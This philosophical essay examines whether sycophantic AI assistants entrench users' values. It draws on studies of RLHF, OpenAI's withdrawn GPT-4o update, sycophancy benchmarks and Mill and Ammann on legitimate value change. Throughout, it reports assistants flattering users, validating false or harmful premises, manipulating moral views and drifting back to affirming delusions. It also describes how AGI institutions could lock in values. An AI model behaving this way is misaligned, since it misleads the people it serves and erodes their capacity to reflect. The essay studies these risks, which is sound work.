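# Sycophantic AI and the Entrenchment of Human Values

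## Two opposite worries about AI and human values

AI assistants are programs that converse in ordinary language, and people ask them for advice about their lives as well as help with tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, examined a random sample of a million conversations and found that in roughly 6% of them someone wanted to know what to do in their own life. Most of these conversations were about health, work, relationships or money. Ethics was a smaller, separate category, but whether to leave a marriage or report a colleague is also a moral question, even if it is counted under relationships or work.

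Suppose one such person, Ruth, talks to an assistant every Sunday for five years about how much of her salary she owes to poor strangers abroad. At first she thinks she owes them little and that her money should stay with her family and her town.

This could end badly in two ways. In one, Ruth finishes the five years giving away half her income and cannot say why. No argument persuaded her, but the assistant's wording made her old view seem a little worse each week. She would have stopped the conversations if she had known in advance how they would change her mind. In the other, Ruth finishes with the same view she started with. During those years she worked for some months in Malawi and fell out with a friend over the subject, and either experience might have changed her mind. But each time she took her doubts to the assistant, it agreed with her existing view and helped her dismiss them.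 *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) briefly mentions this possibility that an assistant that anchors people to their present values may keep them from experiences that would have helped them grow.

Neither outcome is easy to spot from outside. Ruth might also have changed her mind because she met a good argument, or kept her view after fairly considering the other side. Comparing her views in the first week with those in the last would not distinguish these cases from the bad ones. Chat transcripts have a similar limit. Anthropic concedes that its transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

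### Drift, reflection and lock-in

Value drift is change in what a person or a society values through a process they would not endorse. The process matters because people's values change all the time, and much of the change is welcome. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI models, contains a rubric that distinguishes such drift from acceptable change. If a user thinks an AI's perspective over, integrates it with care and feels that the new view represents their own values, the rubric counts this as genuine moral learning. It also does not flag cases where the AI corrects a factual mistake and the user's values adjust to the facts. However, someone who had been skilfully manipulated by an assistant would also feel that the new view was their own, so it is safer to ask whether they would accept the process if they knew how it had worked.

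Drift can narrow a person's values without making them alien or wicked. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes "value collapse", in which people slide from the many things they originally cared about towards thin objectives that are easy to optimise. Ruth might stop caring about her neighbours, her church and the particular people her money reaches, and care only about a figure for lives saved per pound.

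Reflection is examining one's values, and possibly changing them, in light of arguments, experience and other people's views. A person's idealised values are the ones they would reach after reflecting under conditions they regard as good. For Ruth, those conditions might be having her facts right, having plenty of time, and hearing from the best critics of her view.

*Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats*, a January 2024 memo by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, explains why it is hard to keep people who reflect on their values from settling on a final value system too early while also keeping them from adopting a bad one. Without something like a duty to listen to new value systems, they will probably settle too early. But some value systems may be traps, meaning that they are both "viral" and "bad". The memo calls a value system viral for a person if merely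 considering it gives them a better than even chance of adopting it permanently, and bad if it is at most 1% as good as the one they would reach through a perfect process of reflection. The best ideas are likely to be viral too, so people would have to tell good viral ideas from bad ones without considering either. These thresholds are stipulated, and nobody can yet describe the perfect process. The problem doesn't depend on those details, because whatever protects people from traps may also keep them from being persuaded by arguments that should change their minds.

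Value lock-in is the extreme case of a closed mind, in which values, usually a whole society's, have permanently or nearly permanently stopped responding to reasons for revising them. Ruth alone cannot produce it, because she will die and her children may disagree with her.

### What makes a change of values bad?

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true because they get the moral facts right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) opens with the claim that a man called Nigel ought to keep his promise. This claim purports to report a fact, just as the claim that Nyx is a black cat does, and it is true if the facts are as it says. Some realists add that moral facts do not depend on what anybody thinks or does, and this addition bears on drift. If Ruth owes a tenth of her salary to strangers whatever anyone believes, then losing that view is a change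 for the worse, even if she is delighted with the change. Realism also makes sense of talk about moral progress and backsliding, but it does not supply a way to tell which has occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* points out that facts that do not depend on our thinking are the ones we could all be wrong about.

Moral anti-realism is the view that no moral facts hold independently of what anyone values. It comes in three main forms. Noncognitivists think that "stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval and does not aim at truth. Error theorists think that such claims do aim at truth but are never true, because nothing has the property of being morally wrong. Non-objectivists think that moral facts exist but depend on us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a diamond, which is made of carbon whatever people believe but is worth $1,000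 only because of what people think it is worth. Anti-realism does not imply relativism, the separate doctrine that morality varies from one group to another. It also does not always rule out moral knowledge, just as a jeweller can know what a diamond is worth even though its value depends on what people think.

An anti-realist who dislikes what the assistant did to Ruth therefore cannot object that it led her away from a moral truth independent of everyone's values. On some non-objectivist views, a thorough enough change in everybody's values would also change the moral facts. The objection has to rest on somebody's values, and the obvious candidates, Ruth's values before and after the change, are poor standards. Almost any change in what she most deeply cares about is a loss by her original values, even if people would later regard it as growing up, and almost any completed change is a gain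 by her final values, even if a cult produced it.

One way to resolve this is to appeal to Ruth's idealised values, meaning what she would endorse after reflecting under good conditions. On this account, the assistant wronged her if it changed her by a route that she would reject after such reflection. The same standard covers the opposite case, in which the assistant's agreement kept her from reflecting. If reflection would have led her to give more, she has a complaint even though her values did not change.

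The standard may not always give a single answer. Ruth might reach one view after a year of reading economics and a conflicting one after a year among the people her money would help, and she might regard both as good ways of making up her mind. A realist can say that at most one of these views is correct, even if nobody knows which. An anti-realist has no independent truth to appeal to and may have to accept that, on some questions, Ruth has no single set of idealised values. Many cases are still clear. If the assistant gave her a false figure for what a charity achieves, and her priorities shifted because of it, she would reject the shift as soon as she learned the truth. Realists can use the standard too, because good conditions for reflection are probably their best guide to facts that they cannot simply look up.

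### Where the worry about drift came from

In 2018 Wei Dai argued that AI could corrupt human values even while doing its best to serve them. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* describes Dai, a computer engineer, as known for work on cryptography and for long-standing contributions to AI safety. The argument starts from two faults of machine-learning systems, which learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. These systems may do well on inputs that resemble their examples but badly on unfamiliar ones, a problem known as distributional shift. They also tend to have adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that the system gets them badly wrong.

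Dai saw no reason to think that human value judgments are any different. On this view, our values make sense in the small region of possible situations we are used to and give close to random answers outside it. AI could take people out of that region in several ways without anyone intending harm. It might give them power, or new circumstances, faster than their moral development could keep up. It might offer pleasures that some part of their motivation cannot resist, as video games and social media already do for some people. Even a sincere attempt to find out what a person most wants carries this risk, because it searches for whatever that person's judgment rates highest, and some of the highest ratings will be mistakes. And if Ruth asked for the strongest case for giving everything away, she might get a wrong argument that she could not resist.

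Dai paired this with the problem of deliberate manipulation, where the attacker has an advantage. Someone who wants to instil a value in Ruth can check whether she has adopted it, so an AI can easily learn the task. Protecting her is harder because it requires telling manipulation from useful discussion, and it is unclear how to do that. *Full-Stack Alignment* still lists a version of this problem as open, namely how to evaluate whether an AI agent is giving genuine moral assistance or subtly manipulating the person it helps.

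The analogy with machine learning drew two objections. One researcher replied that people can reason explicitly, and so should often be able to notice when a situation is too unfamiliar for their intuitions to be reliable. Explicit reasoning has coped well with environments very unlike the ones in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning check each other, but noted that both can err in the same direction, as they do when people reason towards what they want to believe, and doubted that the check would hold against a powerful optimiser. The other objection was more basic, and raised the anti-realist's difficulty again: it is unclear how a person's values can be mistaken if those values are themselves the standard. Dai's tentative answer was that values resulting from random extrapolation seem more arbitrary than ones a person learned as a child or can support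 with deep philosophical reasons, but this is an intuition about which values deserve weight and falls well short of a test.

Dai's November 2025 essay *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* still lists distributional shift in humans and intentional or unintentional manipulation by AI among the problems that need more attention.

By then the worry still rested mostly on argument. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) adds an experiment in which short, naturalistic conversations with a persuasive chatbot shifted people's moral judgments, and the shift persisted for 14 days. Because the chatbot pushed people in a chosen direction, the result bears more on deliberate manipulation than on the accidental kind, and two weeks is much shorter than Ruth's five years. Still, the experiment makes it hard to maintain that people's moral views are too stable for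 a chatbot to change.

### How a set of values could last

Most attempts to make a society's values permanent have failed because rulers died and their successors wanted something else, foreign armies invaded, or new technologies favoured new ways of living. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove these obstacles. By AGI they mean AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They claim that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

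The argument begins with how an institution could preserve its founders' values. A written constitution records very little of what its drafters thought, so later readers have to guess how it applies to cases nobody foresaw. An institution with AGI could instead preserve whole minds, either emulations of human brains or artificial minds that had studied the founders' values closely, and ask them about each new case. Keeping several copies protects the record against decay. If each copy has a 1% chance of error, and errors strike independently, then a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and a vote among five about once in 100,000. Storing the copies in different places makes it less likely that a single fire or earthquake damages them all.

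The institution would also need staff who stayed loyal to the stored values. Human officials have ambitions of their own, but AI systems could do all the essential work if somebody had learned how to give them the intended goals. Their goals might still drift as they learned about the world. To counter this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind for any important decision, reset ordinary systems often, and let many slightly different systems vote, which would cancel out random changes. If it also held unchallenged military and economic power, it could monitor potential rivals and rebuild after any disaster short of a global one.

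Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman regard the points about storage and defence as solid and the one about loyalty as less certain. They do not claim to have identified every possible source of drift, and nobody has solved how to give AI systems the intended goals. They are most confident about stability over millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve that by stagnating. They argue that such an institution is feasible, but leave open how likely people are to want one or manage to agree on one.

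One caveat in *AGI and Lock-in* connects lock-in with reflection. Perhaps all institutions that take philosophy seriously would come to behave in much the same way, wherever they started, as might happen if some form of moral realism is true. An institution could then hold on to arbitrary values only by refusing to pursue certain philosophical questions. However, stability does not have to exclude reflection. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that it might be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

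Their definition of lock-in is broader than the one above. Global value lock-in occurs when the range of values that powerful actors might ever adopt shrinks sharply and becomes very unlikely to widen again. They acknowledge that, as a drawback, this definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze today's best guess from the settled view of a society that has reflected for a long time and remains open to changing its mind. That distinction is the important one for anyone worried about assistants that agree too readily.

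### The case for acting early

Drift and durability together suggest an argument for early commitment. If AI will soon be able to change what people value by means they would reject, and can also hold values steady for a very long time, then perhaps people should fix their present values in AI systems and institutions now, while those values are still their own.

Dai has described how such a defence could go wrong. In a volatile world, frightened people might ask their AIs to protect them from value drift when they cannot effectively tell drift from philosophical progress, and so lock in whatever they currently think their values are. Ruth's second outcome raises a related doubt that doesn't depend on anyone asking for protection. Assistants are prone to sycophancy, which means they shift their answers towards what the user believes or wants to hear, whatever the merits. If sycophancy hardens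 the views people already hold, those who commit early may be committing to values they have had less and less occasion to question. Does this risk weaken the case for early commitment, and does it give people a reason to protect their ability to reflect instead of the values they hold now?

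## What sycophancy is and why assistants show it

Suppose Helen and Omar each ask an assistant whether it is wrong to eat meat. Helen adds that she thinks it is, and Omar adds that he thinks it isn't. The assistant tells Helen mostly about how animals suffer in factory farms and concludes that she is right, but it tells Omar mostly about nutrition and tradition and concludes that he is right. Their messages were identical except for the stated view, so that view must have changed the answer, which makes the assistant sycophantic.

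One pair of answers can't show whether an assistant is sycophantic, because assistants answer the same message somewhat differently by chance. A researcher has to send each version many times and compare the averages. A third version, in which the user states no view, helps distinguish sycophancy from ordinary agreement. If the assistant usually tells such users that eating meat is wrong, then Helen got its ordinary answer and only Omar's was changed to suit his view.

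Some shifts are also justified. If Helen mentions a new study of pain in fish, the assistant should take it into account. On factual matters, even an opinion given without reasons can be evidence, as when a pharmacist says that two drugs interact. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2026) describe separating sycophantic shifts from rational ones as a central difficulty in studying sycophancy. An assistant that never changed its answers would also be bad, and *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that efforts to suppress sycophancy can push models in that direction.

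### Agreement, flattery and silence

An assistant can be sycophantic by agreeing with a claim, as when Omar says that pigs cannot feel pain and the assistant goes along with it. Social sycophancy instead concerns the user's actions, outlook or self-image. For example, Omar says that he put beef stock in his vegetarian sister's soup without telling her, and the assistant replies that he was only trying to get dinner on the table. That may even be true. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that a sycophantic answer can be factually accurate, unlike a hallucination, in which a model produces statements with no basis in reality or in its data. Checking facts will therefore miss a good deal of flattery.

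Human flatterers usually want something from the person they flatter. An assistant has no obvious motive of this kind, and Du and colleagues attribute its sycophancy to training data, training objectives and design choices. They also note that it mostly comes after the user has revealed a view or a feeling, and that it usually happens in private, where no one else can react skeptically. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, suggest that the lack of an obvious motive could make the flattery more effective, since people are used to distrusting flatterers who stand to gain.

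Ryu and colleagues divide sycophancy into an active and a passive form. They draw on the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of "face", the social value that people try to maintain when they deal with one another. People want approval, and they also want to be free to decide for themselves. Active sycophancy serves the wish for approval through praise and agreement, and it disparages the alternatives. Passive sycophancy serves the wish for freedom by not challenging the user. One dilemma in their experiment concerned a friend who had confessed to a crime for which an innocent person was under suspicion. If the user decided to report the friend, an actively sycophantic assistant would praise the user's moral courage. A passively sycophantic one would reply that the decision belonged entirely to the user and that "whatever you choose is valid".

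The test with Helen and Omar misses passive sycophancy, because the assistant could give both of them the same answer, that diet is a personal matter and any choice is fine. A better test is to ask the assistant about a stranger who reasons exactly as Omar does. If it finds three holes in the stranger's reasoning and none in Omar's, it is holding back. In the bad outcome where Ruth's view of what she owes to poor strangers never changed, her assistant may never have praised that view in five years. It could have been enough that the assistant never raised an objection when she had doubts.

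### Courtesy, tailoring and neutrality

A good assistant can be warm without being sycophantic. It can tell Omar kindly that his sister has reason to be angry, where a sycophantic assistant might not say so at all. It can also sympathize with his feelings while disagreeing about what he did. *FIGS* (2026) tests this distinction with 500 scenarios, in each of which a simulated user follows a plan for five messages. In 390 of them, the user presses for agreement in some familiar way, such as asking for feedback on their work. The rest test whether the assistant gives support when it is appropriate, so a model can't get a good result simply by being disagreeable.

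Tailoring an answer to someone's circumstances isn't sycophantic either. If Omar has an iron deficiency and Helen doesn't, they should get different advice about giving up meat. Cases are harder when a person's values are part of the circumstances. If Helen asks for a week of dinner recipes, the assistant should leave out the meat, because she wants help living by her view and hasn't asked whether it is correct. But if she asks whether she is being unfair to her meat-eating husband, her view is part of what is in question, and the assistant shouldn't treat it as settled. People don't always make clear which kind of help they want, and probably don't always know.

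An assistant might also decline to take sides on a contested question. If it gives Helen and Omar the same arguments for and against eating meat, their stated views have not changed its answer. It would fail the test if it offered objections only to Helen. A neutral answer differs from passive sycophancy because it includes considerations the user may have hoped to avoid, though both leave the decision to the user. In the experiment by Ryu and colleagues, the neutral assistant pointed out that reporting the friend could protect an innocent person but would break the friend's trust, and asked whether the user had considered both sides. An assistant that said only that reasonable people disagree would be much closer to passive sycophancy.

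### Measuring sycophancy without an answer key

Researchers can test whether pressure makes a model answer factual questions incorrectly. Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni's test, PARROT, puts the same question to a model twice, once neutrally and once with an authority asserting a false answer. They sort the results into eight categories to distinguish a model that gave a wrong answer because of pressure from one that was already wrong.

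Nobody can look up the correct answer to whether Ruth should give away half her income, even if, as a moral realist may think, one exists. Researchers therefore have to compare an assistant's answer with something else, and each of the usual substitutes has a weakness.

The simplest baseline for measuring sycophancy is the model's answer when the user states no view. Comparing it with the answer the model gives after the user states a view shows whether that view changes the answer, but this comparison misses flattery already in the baseline. If an assistant tells everyone that their diet is fine, the baseline is already sycophantic and the measured shift is zero.

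Other researchers compare models with people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This method can reveal flattery that a model gives to everybody, but the result depends on which people the models are compared with, and some of them may be too harsh.

A third approach is to have a judge, often another AI model, score each answer against written criteria. This works for almost any conversation, but the scores depend on somebody's opinion about how much an assistant should challenge users.

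Researchers can also test for sycophancy in disputes between two people by giving a model each side's account, without having to decide who is right. *The Moral Cost of Agreement* (Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which models endorsed both sides of the same moral conflict, depending on which side the user presented. Since both sides cannot be entirely in the right, at least one of the endorsements must have depended partly on who was asking.

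### How training rewards agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text, then train it to imitate examples of good answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. These people cannot judge every answer the model writes in training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. Finally, the assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

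Sycophancy can enter when raters choose between answers. A rater who sees nothing wrong with eating meat will tend to find an answer that agrees with them better argued. They need not be vain or careless, because that answer looks correct to them. A conscientious rater can catch a mistake on a factual question by looking up the answer, but on a question of values there may be nothing to look up.

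Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this pattern in a public dataset of human preferences that Anthropic had collected. They labelled features of the answers, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict from those features which answer people preferred. The model was correct on 71.3% of comparisons not used to fit it, about as accurate as a far larger reward model trained on the same data. Other things being equal, people preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences, and this feature was consistently among the best predictors. They also preferred truthful answers.

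Training can turn people's slight preference for agreement into a much stronger tendency to agree in the assistant. Suppose that two answers are equally good in other respects and that people pick the agreeing one 55% of the time. In the standard mathematical treatment, the reward model gives that answer an advantage of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Training to the optimum then multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by exp(0.2/β), where β is the strength of a penalty for departing from the starting model. With β = 0.1, an assistant that agreed half the time before training would agree about 88% of the time afterwards. Real training may stop short of this optimum, and other parts of the reward may counteract the effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) notes that earlier work often left it unclear whether the reward, the training algorithm or their combination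 caused the amplification, and sets out to trace how people's comparisons affect the assistant's behaviour.

More recent evidence complicates the first step. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three preference datasets, including the one that Sharma and colleagues used, with a grader that took into account whether the user's claim was valid. People preferred somewhat more validating answers on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate, and it is useful for an assistant to learn to agree with people when they are right. The pressure towards unwarranted agreement varies with the subject, the user's openness and the way the raters worked.

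Preference data may not be the only cause. Ryu and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable, especially when users expressed emotion. A company that trains its model to be friendly could therefore make it somewhat sycophantic, even if its raters were careful.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of training going wrong in this way comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

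OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory generally did so. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

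This was an early assessment by the company responsible, and it does not isolate the effect of any single change. But OpenAI had little reason to invent the failure of its own checks. The model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off. None of the tests before release specifically tracked sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh the testers' vague unease against the favourable results, and it decided to release the model.

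The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, and a model that pleases people too much does well on those. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to hold back a model over its behaviour even when its ratings are good. That should help with flattery this blatant, but milder sycophancy, spread over months of conversations about someone's values, would be harder to notice.

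### Measurements from 2026

In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the independent researcher Keough audited eight versions of Google's Gemini models from three generations. Keough wrote 350 prompts designed to elicit sycophancy and collected 8,830 answers between October 2025 and January 2026. An AI judge scored each answer from 1, for a neutral reply or an appropriate refusal, to 5, for enthusiastic validation of a false or harmful premise. Without any special instruction, the models averaged 2.21, but the average varied a great deal with the type of prompt.

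| What the user does | Mean sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| Demands praise for their intellect or abilities | 3.27 |
| Seeks approval of a lifestyle or other personal choice | 2.32 |
| Relies on faulty logic or mathematics | 2.29 |
| Claims expertise in support of a false statement | 1.98 |
| Assumes something false about the world | 1.94 |
| Seeks approval of something unethical they have done | 1.81 |
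| Asks for help with something ethically doubtful | 1.72 |

The low scores at the bottom of the table are encouraging, since they concern conduct that many people would condemn. But Omar's diet and Ruth's giving look more like personal choices, which come second in the table. Scores for that category are also the least reliable, since Keough's four AI judges disagreed most about it when they scored the same sample of answers. Checking for refusals would not help much either, because nearly one answer in five counted as a refusal or a challenge and still scored 3 or more for sycophancy. For example, when a user wanted support for claiming 90% of their house as a home office, the model declined to endorse the claim but warmly validated the spirit of the protest.

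The scores warrant some caution because the main judge was one of the Gemini models under audit, although a model from another company agreed with it on 93% of verdicts about whether an answer had refused. Keough, three family members and one other person from the same circle also rated 73 answers, chosen because the judge had been unsure about them. Their sycophancy scores correlated only weakly with the judge's (0.23). The ranking of prompt types is more informative than the exact scores, but neither shows how often the models are sycophantic in ordinary conversations, because the prompts were adversarial.

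When Keough told the models to put truth above agreement and to challenge false premises, the average score fell from 2.21 to 1.16, and the score for demands for praise fell from 3.27 to 1.28. So the models could be much less sycophantic than they were by default. A longer instruction, which made the models work through a series of checks before answering, did worse than this short one in seven of the eight versions. It is less clear how far the short instruction would help Ruth, because it concerned truth and false premises, and her view about what she owes strangers may contain no error of fact or logic.

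An instruction may also wear off. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) ran long conversations between AI models and simulated users with delusions. When asked partway through to be honest, the models openly disagreed with the user, but they drifted back to affirming the delusion within a few turns. They could still criticise the same claims correctly outside the conversation. Luthra guesses that a model's own earlier agreement outweighs a brief correction. The samples were small, and most of the work used a single model, Claude Haiku 5.5. The setup also differs from Keough's audit, where the instruction was in place from the start. Even so, someone who has talked to an assistant every week for years is closer to Luthra's setting than to a single question with a fresh instruction.

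Zhou and colleagues measured sycophancy in moral judgments directly. They gave three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 short, ambiguous stories, such as one about a financial analyst who used unapproved software because he thought it would reduce errors. The models rated each act from −5 (not acceptable) to +5 (acceptable), first with no view from the user and then with the user proposing a rating of −5, −2, +2 or +5. The sycophancy value is the amount by which the model's rating moved closer to the user's:

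|B − T| − |I − T|

Here B is the model's rating when the user states no view, I is its rating after the user states one, and T is the rating the user proposed. In stories about care and harm, for instance, the largest model's average went from −2.35 to −3.79 when the user proposed −5. The gap between the model's average and the user's rating shrank from 2.65 to 1.21, so the sycophancy value was 1.44.

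The models followed strong disapproval much more readily than strong approval. When users proposed −5, ratings moved towards them in all 15 combinations of model and moral domain, by between 0.6 and 3.8 points on average, and 11 of the shifts were statistically significant. When users proposed +5, Zhou and colleagues found no significant movement towards them in any combination, and some ratings moved the other way. For the largest model, the direction of the shifts at +5 is doubtful, because the published values have the opposite sign from the one its average ratings imply. The shifts at +5 were small in all three models, with no average moving by more than about 0.6 points. A lack of room on the scale cannot explain the weaker response to approval, because most ratings started below zero and had further to go up than down.

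When the user proposed a mildly disapproving score of −2 for stories about fairness, the largest model's average rose from −3.43 to −2.46. Agreeing with the user made the model more lenient, so sycophancy need not push anyone towards an extreme.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models more willing to urge caution than to give permission, though their experiment did not test this. The experiment used only five stories per domain, and the models gave only a number, without reasons. The strong versions of the prompts also included a claim of clear consensus, so some of the shift in the models' answers may reflect deference to the supposed majority.

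In all these stories, a third party had done the questionable thing. Models seem much more willing to approve when the user did it, as the comparison with humans by Cheng and colleagues suggests. Someone who describes a quarrel to an assistant may therefore find support for their own behaviour and for their low opinion of the other person's behaviour.

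## When a stable value is entrenched and when it is a considered conviction

Support of this kind does not always entrench people's values, since they may discount it or hear the other side from a friend. Whether it has done so depends on what counts as an entrenched value, and lasting a long time is not enough. Many people reasonably believe at eighty, as they did at twenty, that it is wrong to be cruel to children.

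A value is entrenched when it no longer responds to considerations that its holder would count as reasons to revise it. Suppose Ruth thinks she owes poor strangers little, partly because she believes aid rarely reaches them. She would agree that evidence to the contrary is a reason to give more. In Malawi she sees a clinic that runs well on donations. If she thinks about it for a month and decides that her own town still has the stronger claim on her, her view is a considered conviction, provided that what she saw could have changed it. But suppose she tells her AI assistant about the clinic, and it replies that one clinic proves nothing and offers a new argument for her old conclusion. If she would have been satisfied with her view after that conversation whatever she had seen in Malawi, her view is entrenched.

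Entrenchment is hard to observe because the definition concerns what would have happened. One practical test is to ask people in advance what would count against their view, show it to them, and see whether anything about the view changes, even if the conclusion doesn't. Ruth might keep her view but hold it less firmly, or allow an exception for medical aid. Entrenchment also comes in degrees, and someone can be entrenched about charity but open about marriage.

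The phrase "their holder would count" keeps us from calling people entrenched merely because they ignore arguments that we like. Helen, who thinks it is wrong to eat meat, doesn't count the taste of bacon as a reason to change her mind, so ignoring it doesn't make her entrenched. But an assistant may also influence what someone counts as a reason, and then the standard for testing their values shifts along with the values.

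A value can also be untested without being entrenched. A man who grew up on a remote cattle farm and never met a vegetarian might change his mind about eating meat in his first conversation with one. An assistant that only keeps objections away from its users leaves them in the same position, and one frank friend can fix that by raising the objections. Entrenchment is worse because hearing them makes no difference.

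Entrenchment is also different from closed-mindedness, which Battaly (2018) defines as an unwillingness or inability to engage seriously with relevant intellectual options. Ruth is willing to engage, and she brings her doubts to the assistant because she wants to think them through. The problem is the assistant she uses to do it. A fairly open-minded person could end up with entrenched values in this way.

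### Conviction, confidence and conformity

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), distinguished between presuming an opinion true because everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has, and assuming it true in order to prevent anyone from refuting it. Mill was attacking governments and majorities that silence dissent, and an assistant that agrees with its user does not silence anyone. But his argument also applies without censorship, because it rests on the claim that we can rely on our judgment only while we have discussion and experience at hand to correct it.

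For a conviction to remain considered, the person who holds it has to stay open to objections, even if she has examined it carefully in the past. If someone heard every serious objection to her politics in 1995 and answered them well, but has taken in none since, her conviction may have been considered then and have since become entrenched.

Mill also wrote that absolute princes, and others used to unlimited deference, usually feel "complete confidence in their own opinions on nearly all subjects". Ordinary people hear others dispute their views, so they are that confident only in opinions shared by everyone around them. A sycophantic assistant puts an ordinary person a little closer to a prince's position.

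Mill's account of ordinary people shows how conformity differs from entrenchment. He remarks that the same causes that made a man a Churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. A conformist's values may last a lifetime if his neighbours' values do, or change within a month if theirs change. His values follow reasons only to the extent that his neighbours are a good guide to those reasons. A sycophantic assistant instead conforms to the user, who may still mistake its agreement for an independent opinion.

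High confidence is also different from entrenchment. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found that when an assistant bases the information it provides on the user's own hypothesis, the user becomes more confident without getting any closer to the truth. That is bad, but a confident user may still respond to evidence. Someone who is 99% sure of a claim, and then meets evidence twenty times likelier if the claim is false than if it is true, should drop to about 83%. If she does, she was very confident but still responsive. Someone who is 60% sure and stays at 60% after the same evidence is unresponsive, even though he sounds much more open-minded. People rarely assign percentages to their values, but they can likewise hold them firmly and still respond to evidence, or hold them loosely and not respond. High confidence may still lead to entrenchment, because people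 who feel sure tend to stop looking for evidence.

Entrenchment, unlike lock-in, need not last. Ruth's view might come loose if she changed to a blunter assistant.

Tools built to detect drift can miss entrenchment. *Who's in Charge?* uses a rubric to identify cases in which an AI has distorted a user's value judgments, and it classifies users who explicitly keep their original values despite the AI's input as unaffected. That is sensible when the danger is that the AI will impose its values, but the rubric would also classify as unaffected the Ruth who took her doubts to her assistant for five years and came away each time with the view she had brought.

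### Ammann on changes that people should be free to make

If nothing about Ruth has changed, it is fair to ask how anyone has harmed her. Nora Ammann (2023) argues in *Premise one* and the essays that follow it that human values are malleable, that some ways of changing them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems can influence how they change. It follows that AI can do harm both by causing illegitimate changes and by obstructing legitimate ones.

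According to Ammann, people's values change in several ways. One value may replace another. For example, a meat-eater may become convinced that animals matter morally and turn vegetarian. People may also add a value, such as compassion, or refine one they have, as when a woman who took honesty to mean not saying false things comes to think it also rules out misleading people with true ones. Ammann thinks some change of this kind is unavoidable because nobody is born with a complete picture of the world. People keep meeting situations they have no attitude towards yet, and new technology adds more. Reliable contraception, for instance, raised questions about sex, marriage and the role of women that earlier generations had not faced in that form.

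To show that the process matters, Ammann compares people who all come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively until he learns to appreciate the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. They end up with the same value, so the value cannot explain why Elsa's case is troubling and Daniel's is not. Ammann argues that the difference is control. Daniel directed the process and could have slowed, redirected or abandoned it at any point, while the cult took most of that control away from Elsa. Finley's case falls between these two. Finley had no particular interest in jazz until a recommendation algorithm repeatedly suggested videos about it. Nobody coerced Finley, but the algorithm served commercial aims and may have exploited compulsive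 habits. Ammann considers this case only partly legitimate.

This standard differs from the appeal to idealised values, and one reader suggested combining the two. Some changes might be acceptable even though nobody can stop them halfway, like crossing a hanging bridge where pausing is dangerous, provided that both the present person and their idealised self would approve. Ammann was wary of this, because a person may have several idealised selves and nobody knows what any of them would accept. Ammann admitted that a test of process also has a drawback, because it would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful.

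In 2023, the claim that AI can influence people's values rested mainly on analogies with media, advertising and education. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* has since provided direct evidence. The claim about obstruction needs more argument, because one can accept that Daniel did nothing wrong in learning to love jazz and still doubt that hindering this change would have harmed him.

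Ammann begins with a society that systematically or arbitrarily stops people from taking up pursuits that might change their values. Most people would call it authoritarian. It restricts both freedom from others' arbitrary power and the freedom that the philosopher Charles Taylor defended, which consists in having determined the shape of one's own life. Ammann then argues that the freedom to revise one's values passes three well-known tests.

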